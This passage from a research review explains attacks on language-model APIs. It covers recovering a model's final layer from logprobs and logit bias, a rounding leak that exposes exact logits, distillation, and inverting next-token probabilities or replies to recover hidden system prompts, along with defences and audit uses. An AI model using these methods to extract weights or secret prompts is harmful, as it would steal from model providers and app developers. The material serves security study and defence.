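| Only the chosen token | 3.7 | 18.0 |

An API that returned logprobs and accepted biases, but never both in the same query, would force attackers to make about 15 times as many queries. This might make an attack on a large model too expensive, but it wouldn't make one impossible.

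Adding random noise to the logits can also stop the attack, but it makes the probabilities less accurate for everyone. The small errors from storing weights at low precision do not protect a model. The researchers found the same hidden dimension with the same number of queries when they stored the weights of Llama 7B with 8 or 4 bits each instead of 16.

Another defence is to mislead the attacker about the model's width by adding columns to the last layer and feeding them random numbers too small to affect the text. Carlini and colleagues used this to make GPT-2 Small look as if it had 1,024 dimensions instead of 768. A provider could also use an output layer that doesn't confine the logits to a smaller space, but this requires training a new model.

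After the researchers disclosed the attack, OpenAI and Google changed their APIs to prevent it or make it more expensive. Finlayson and colleagues thought OpenAI was relying for protection on the inefficiency of attacks that use only the chosen token. They pointed out that this protection weakens once someone has mapped a model's output space and published the map.

### What APIs return in 2026

Access to probabilities is less common among the newest models. Liu and colleagues compared several APIs in April 2026. Sampling settings here include the temperature and limits on which tokens the model may choose.

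| API | Logprobs returned | User can change sampling settings |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI GPT-5 | None | No |
| Anthropic Claude | None | Yes |
| Azure OpenAI | Top 5 | Yes |
| OpenAI GPT-4 | Top 20 | Yes |
| Google Gemini | Top 20 | Yes |

The comparison leaves out logit bias, so it doesn't show which of these APIs still let users combine it with logprobs, as the 2024 attack did. That attack would need fewer queries with 20 logprobs than with five, since each query could reveal 19 logits instead of four, but only if users could bias tokens and see the resulting logprobs. Without a bias, they would see logprobs for only the 20 most likely tokens for each prompt, and these tokens differ from one prompt to the next.

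Some services still offer a logit bias setting. A paper from October 2026 cites the current documentation of OpenRouter, which gives access to models from many providers through one API, as an example. Some models behind such an interface may not accept the setting.

### A leak through rounding

*Logit Leakage through Floating-Point Bias Addition* (Chen and Gong, 2026) describes a leak that remains even if an API returns only the chosen token. Earlier attacks recover the differences between logits but not their overall level, which softmax discards. With exact arithmetic, adding biases to the logits could not reveal the level. But computers round the results of these additions, and the paper shows that the rounding depends on the level.

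Computers store large numbers with coarser steps than small ones. A computer that keeps three significant digits, for example, would use steps of 0.01 for numbers just below 10 and 0.1 for those just above. Two tokens, A and B, have logits of 9.00 and 8.00 in one model and 8.50 and 7.50 in another. Both models give the tokens the same probabilities. We then add a bias of 1.00 to A and 2.03 to B.

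- In the first model, A gets 10.0 and B gets 10.03, which the computer rounds to 10.0. The two tokens tie, and the computer picks A if its rule for ties favours A.
- In the second model, A gets 9.50 and B gets 9.53. Nothing needs rounding, so the computer picks B.

The chosen token therefore gives information about the level of the logits that the original probabilities do not contain. Real systems have much finer steps, but the steps double in size at every power of two, so the same effect occurs. Chen and Gong proved that an attacker can recover the exact logits of two tokens with at most 52 queries. The proof assumes that the system always picks the token with the highest score, that the scores stay the same between queries, and that the attacker already knows a range that contains them. If the attacker also has the differences between all the logits, one exact logit is enough to calculate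 the rest.

In tests on 11 public models with up to 4 billion parameters, the method assumed one range per model and recovered both logits exactly in 504 of 704 cases, which were all the cases where the assumption held. In the others, it gave a wrong answer or none. A version that tried several ranges and different tokens succeeded on all 128 prompts with a small Qwen3 model in each of three widely used programs for running language models, vLLM, SGLang and llama.cpp. It took about 120 queries per prompt.

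Chen and Gong ran these programs themselves and did not test a commercial service. When they changed the number of prompts that a model processed together, its logits shifted by a few of the smallest possible steps, and 15 of 16 recovered pairs changed. The logits of a busy service that groups requests from many users may therefore not be stable enough for an attack this precise.

The overall level of the logits matters for extraction because adding the same numbers to every token's row of the last layer shifts all the logits equally and leaves the probabilities unchanged. Attacks that use only differences between logits miss this shared part. Chen and Gong recovered the whole layer, including the shared part, for a tiny model with 512 tokens and 64 dimensions, again up to an unknown $G$. This took about 1.4 million token choices, or about 42 for each weight in the layer. They used less than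 2% of these to find the overall level and the rest to find the differences.

The proposed fix is to subtract the largest logit from all the logits before adding any bias. In the example, both models would then start from 0 and −1, and no later query could distinguish them. In a controlled test, this removed all 2,578 cases in which models with equal probabilities had chosen different tokens. Subtracting the largest value after adding the bias, as programs often do to keep the softmax stable, removed none of them. The fix changed no choices in 9,216 tests with random biases, although it can change the choice when two tokens are almost tied. It hides only the overall level of the logits, so an attacker could still recover the differences between them by the older method.

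### One layer and the whole model

Recovering the last layer exposes only a small part of a large model. In the 65-billion-parameter Llama, the layer has 32,000 × 8,192 weights, about 262 million, or 0.4% of the total. Carlini and colleagues saw no obvious way to recover the layer below, because the operations there are not linear. They also saw no immediate practical use for the layer they had recovered. Earlier researchers had copied whole networks exactly, but these were small and used only simple ReLU units. Their methods also rely on tiny changes to the input, which are impossible when the input consists of tokens.

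Someone who wants a model's abilities rather than its exact weights can use distillation, which trains a new model, the student, to imitate the outputs of an existing one, the teacher. For the prompt about the French capital, the teacher's text contains only "Paris", but its probabilities of 0.84, 0.11 and 0.04 also show the student how plausible the alternatives are. Training minimizes the student's log loss against these probabilities, so the student learns the teacher's overconfidence along with its knowledge. Rounding the probabilities to two decimals would do little harm to this training, except for rare tokens. Distillation can also work from text alone, with less information per query, so hiding the logprobs doesn't prevent it. The student can differ from the teacher in size and design and will only approximate it, whereas extraction aims to recover the teacher's actual weights. Carlini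 and colleagues left open whether attacks like theirs add much to the threat that distillation already poses.

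## Recovering a hidden prompt from next-token probabilities

The outputs that reveal a model's last layer also depend on the prompt. Many developers put instructions, called a system prompt or system message, in front of whatever the user types. They keep these instructions secret because a competitor could use them to copy the product. Researchers use the term "language model inversion" for recovering a hidden prompt from a model's outputs.

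### What the unchosen tokens reveal

Suppose two websites use the same model. One has the hidden instruction "Help visitors with cooking" and the other "Help customers of a bank". A user types "Hi" on both. The table gives invented probabilities for the first token of the reply.

| Next token | Cooking site | Bank |
|---|---|---|
| Hello | 0.91 | 0.91 |
| Welcome | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Recipe | 0.0003 | 0.0000004 |
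| Account | 0.0000005 | 0.0002 |

Both sites will probably answer "Hello", so the user can't learn anything about the instructions from the reply. But in the full list of probabilities, "Recipe" is 750 times as likely on the cooking site as on the other. Someone who saw only text would need about 3,300 replies, on average, to get one that began with "Recipe".

Rounding to two decimals would make the two columns identical, so this attack also needs precise probabilities, though not calibrated ones.

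In *Language Model Inversion*, Morris, Zhao and colleagues (2023) tested how long such traces last. They took 100 texts from Wikipedia, replaced one word in the first sentence with a synonym, and compared the model's next-token distributions for the two versions. Far from the replaced word, the KL divergence between the distributions could fall to almost zero, but many of the stored digits still differed. KL divergence weights each token by its probability, so changes in unlikely tokens barely affect it. In the example above, "Recipe" adds only 0.002 nats.

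### From faces to prompts

Reconstructing an input from a model's output is known as model inversion. *Model Inversion Attacks that Exploit Confidence Information and Basic Countermeasures* (Fredrikson, Jha and Ristenpart, 2015) reconstructed faces from classifiers trained to recognize 40 people. The attack started with a blank image and repeatedly changed its pixels to raise the classifier's confidence in a chosen name. Paid workers then tried to match the result to one of five photographs. For the simplest classifier, they picked the right person up to 87% of the time when that person was among the five.

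The researchers mostly used the classifier's weights to compute the direction, but for the simplest classifier they got equally good images from confidence scores alone. Rounding the scores to the nearest 0.05 made the faces unrecognizable. They didn't test whether an attacker could adapt, for example by making larger changes to the pixels.

That attack reveals what a person in the training data looks like, while prompt inversion tries to recover the specific input that produced a given output. Morris and colleagues trained a separate model, called an inverter, to do this from a single next-token distribution. They split the distribution's 32,000 logprobs into 42 pieces and fed these to T5, a small pretrained language model, as if they were 42 words. They trained T5 on 2.33 million prompts to write the prompt that produced each distribution.

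The inverter recovered 27% of new prompts exactly for the base version of Llama 2 7B and 23% for the chat version. Many of its other reconstructions had the right structure but the wrong names. For example, it turned a question about John Steinbeck's *Of Mice and Men* into one about J.D. Salinger's *The Catcher in the Rye*. It needed almost the whole next-token distribution, and its reconstructions were poor when the researchers hid much of it.

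### Reading several steps

Nazir, Finlayson and colleagues (2025), in *Better Language Model Inversion by Compactly Representing Next-Token Distributions*, improved on this by using the distributions for many tokens of the reply instead of only the first. Full distributions would be too large, so they compressed each one to roughly the size of the model's hidden state. The compression loses almost no information because the last layer computes all the logits from the hidden state.

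For Llama 2 7B, the attacker needs the logprobs of about 4,200 tokens instead of 32,000. The attacker subtracts the logprob of a reference token from each of the others, as in the attack on the last layer, and gets the hidden state multiplied by an unknown matrix. The matrix is the same for every prompt, so the inverter can learn to work with it.

The attacker has the model generate 16 or more tokens, always choosing the most likely next token, and collects one compressed list per token. A small network adjusts the size of each list to fit T5. T5's encoder then processes the lists in order, and its decoder generates the prompt one token at a time.

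With only one step, this inverter recovered 27% of prompts for the base model, the same as the older method, which suggests that the compression discards little useful information. The hidden state also contains a lot of information about the input. Słowikowski and Majewski (2026) conclude in *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States* that GPT-2's last-layer hidden states are as sensitive as the original text.

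Later steps help because the probabilities may contain little information about part of a prompt until the model starts writing about it. In one of the paper's examples, the inverter could recover the prompt's word "afraid" only after the model had written "fear". But the two words don't have to be close in meaning, since "felt" became recoverable when the model wrote "have".

The number of steps mattered most for requests about code. An inverter trained on 16 steps recovered 23% of these prompts for Llama 2 Chat when given 16 steps, and 57% when given 32. One likely reason is that the chat model often opens with a stock phrase such as "Sure, I'd be happy to help!", which uses up many of the first 16 tokens.

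### How many prompts the inverter recovers

The table shows the share of prompts each method recovered exactly. Nazir and colleagues trained their inverter on general instructions, so the other two sets test whether it works on unfamiliar kinds of prompt. The third set comes from research on making assistants helpful and harmless, and contains many toxic requests. "Asking" means telling the model to reveal its prompt, using whichever wording worked best.

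| Model | Prompts | Asking | Logprobs, one step | Text only | Logprobs, many steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 Chat | General | 0% | 23.4% | 21.1% | 51.1% |
| Llama 2 Chat | Code | 0% | 8.2% | 16.9% | 60.5% |
| Llama 2 Chat | Helpful and harmless | 0% | 6.6% | 1.2% | 13.0% |
| Llama 2 base | General | 36.5% | 26.6% | 41.0% | 51.2% |
| Llama 2 base | Code | 61.5% | 10.5% | – | 48.1% |
| Llama 2 base | Helpful and harmless | 64.5% | 6.3% | – | 35.4% |
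| Llama 3 Instruct | General | – | – | – | 32.6% |
| Llama 3 Instruct | Code | – | – | – | 21.6% |
| Llama 3 Instruct | Helpful and harmless | – | – | – | 5.1% |

For Llama 2 Chat, the new inverter, which reads probabilities from many steps, had more than twice the recovery rate of the best earlier logprob method on general prompts. On code prompts, it recovered 60%, compared with 17% for the best earlier method of any kind, which used only text.

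Nazir and colleagues suggest that Llama 3 Instruct is harder to invert because its post-training is more robust. But they also trained its inverter for half as long and tested it on 32 steps, instead of the 64 used for Llama 2 Chat. When the inverter for Llama 2 Chat was also trained on 16 steps and tested on 32, its rates were 45%, 57% and 10%. Llama 3 Instruct was still harder to invert, but the shorter training may explain some of the gap.

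Asking the base model for its prompt worked better than any inverter on two of the three sets. Base models tend to continue a text by repeating it, so the right request often makes them copy out the prompt. These figures overstate how well the method works, because the researchers chose the best wording after seeing the results. On code prompts, the wordings recovered only 12.7% on average.

None of the requests recovered a prompt exactly from Llama 2 Chat, which had been instructed not to reveal the prompt. However, *PTP* (Suhail, Naidu and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2024 study by Yiming Zhang and colleagues in which simple requests revealed hidden system prompts in deployed models.

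### Inverters that see only text

Morris and colleagues also trained an inverter on text samples from Llama 2 Chat, and it recovered no prompts exactly. They took this as a sign that logprobs contain more usable information than text. *Extracting Prompts by Inverting LLM Outputs* (Zhang, Morris and Shmatikov, 2024) then showed that a text-only inverter could compete with one using logprobs if given 64 replies to the same prompt. It recovered 21% of prompts for Llama 2 Chat and 41% for the base model, after training on only 30,000 prompts.

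Zhang and colleagues argue that enough replies contain more information than a single distribution. They also point out that T5 was pretrained on text, so it may make better use of text than of lists of numbers.

Recovering a prompt from a single reply is much harder. Ye, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *An Invariant Latent Space Perspective on Language Model Inversion*, used the target model as the decoder, which requires access to its weights. They recovered 10.4% of users' prompts exactly, compared with 4.0% for the inverter by Zhang and colleagues. Some prompts can't be told apart from the text of the reply alone. For example, a model may answer "2" to both "1+1" and "3-1", although the probabilities of other tokens may differ.

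Suhail and colleagues report a much higher figure for single replies. They trained an inverter to write text backwards, starting from the end of a reply and continuing into the prompt. On Qwen3-0.6B Chat, a very small model, they report an exact-match score of 65%, compared with 25% for the method of Zhang and colleagues. On Llama 2 7B Chat, the score was 17%.

These scores probably don't measure the share of whole prompts recovered. The paper gives an average token F1 of 64% for the same test on Qwen. Token F1 combines the share of recovered tokens that belong to the prompt with the share of the prompt's tokens that were recovered. An exact match has a token F1 of 100%, so at most 64% of the prompts can have been recovered exactly. The test also covered only 100 prompts and didn't include the inverter by Nazir and colleagues.

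A language model can also guess the prompt and improve its guesses, without a trained inverter. *Reverse Prompt Engineering* (2024) does this with five replies. In the tests by Suhail and colleagues, the method's exact-match score was below 1%.

### System messages are harder

Most of these tests used short prompts like those a user would type. System messages are often much longer, which makes exact recovery less likely. If an inverter gets each token right 98% of the time, independently of the others, it will recover 67% of 20-token prompts but fewer than 2% of 200-token prompts.

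Nazir and colleagues tested their inverter on two collections of system messages, one of role-playing instructions and one from OpenAI's GPT Store, where people publish custom versions of ChatGPT. They gave each message to Llama 2 Chat, asked "Who are you?" and read the probabilities of the reply. The average token F1 was 38% for the role-playing instructions and 34% for the store messages, compared with 89% for general user prompts. Fine-tuning the inverter on 50 examples from each collection raised these figures to 51% and 44%. The store result is uncertain because it comes from only 29 messages.

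Nazir and colleagues think post-training makes system messages harder to recover by discouraging models from revealing them. Ye and colleagues, who recovered only 0.4% of system prompts exactly, attribute the difficulty to the prompts' length and complexity.

An attacker may not need the exact wording of an app's prompt to copy the app, so Zhang and colleagues care more about whether a recovered prompt has the same meaning. They ask the app ordinary questions, such as what it can be used for, which makes it hard for the provider to tell an attacker from a customer.

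### Limits outside the laboratory

Nazir and colleagues estimate that their inverter needs about 4,600 logprobs per step to recover a prompt from GPT-3.5 Turbo, compared with 100,277 for the older method. An attacker could therefore read 21 steps with fewer logprobs than the older method needs for one. These figures exclude training, which used two million prompts with 16 steps each. At 4,200 logprobs per step, that comes to about 134 billion logprobs. Collecting that many through a commercial API would be impractical, but someone with an open model can compute them on their own hardware, and the training itself took about a week on four graphics cards.

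An attacker could avoid this by training an inverter on an open model and applying it to another model. Nazir and colleagues tried this, using the tokens that the two models share to estimate which hidden state in the first would give logprobs similar to the second's. An inverter trained on Llama 2 7B Chat had a token F1 of 84% on that model's general prompts but only 38% on those given to Mistral 7B Instruct. Zhang and colleagues' text-only inverter scored 61% on Mistral, perhaps because it had learned clues that are less specific to one model.

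The logprob results all come from open models, mostly with 7 or 8 billion parameters, so it is unclear how well the attack would work on leading commercial systems. The attack also needs logprobs for thousands of chosen tokens, which many APIs no longer provide.

Morris and colleagues wrote that the only foolproof protection was to return text alone and set the temperature to zero. The later work on single replies makes this doubtful, because a reply can reveal its prompt even if the model always gives that same reply. More randomness doesn't help much either. When Ye and colleagues raised the temperature from 1 to 2, the share of prompts recovered exactly fell only from about 7% to 4.5%. Adding noise inside the model protected prompts better but made its answers worse.

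### Checking for malicious instructions

Nazir and colleagues mention that inversion could also detect malicious hidden prompts, though they didn't test this. For example, an auditor might want to know whether a shopping assistant has secret instructions to favour one brand. Recovering the general meaning of the prompt might be enough to raise suspicion, but the auditor would also need the brand's name, and inverters often get names wrong.

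An auditor with access to the same model could check a recovered prompt by giving it to the model and comparing the outputs. Suhail and colleagues compare the output text. Comparing logprobs would be a stricter test, because a wrong brand name in the recovered prompt might leave the reply unchanged but would probably alter the probabilities of many other tokens.
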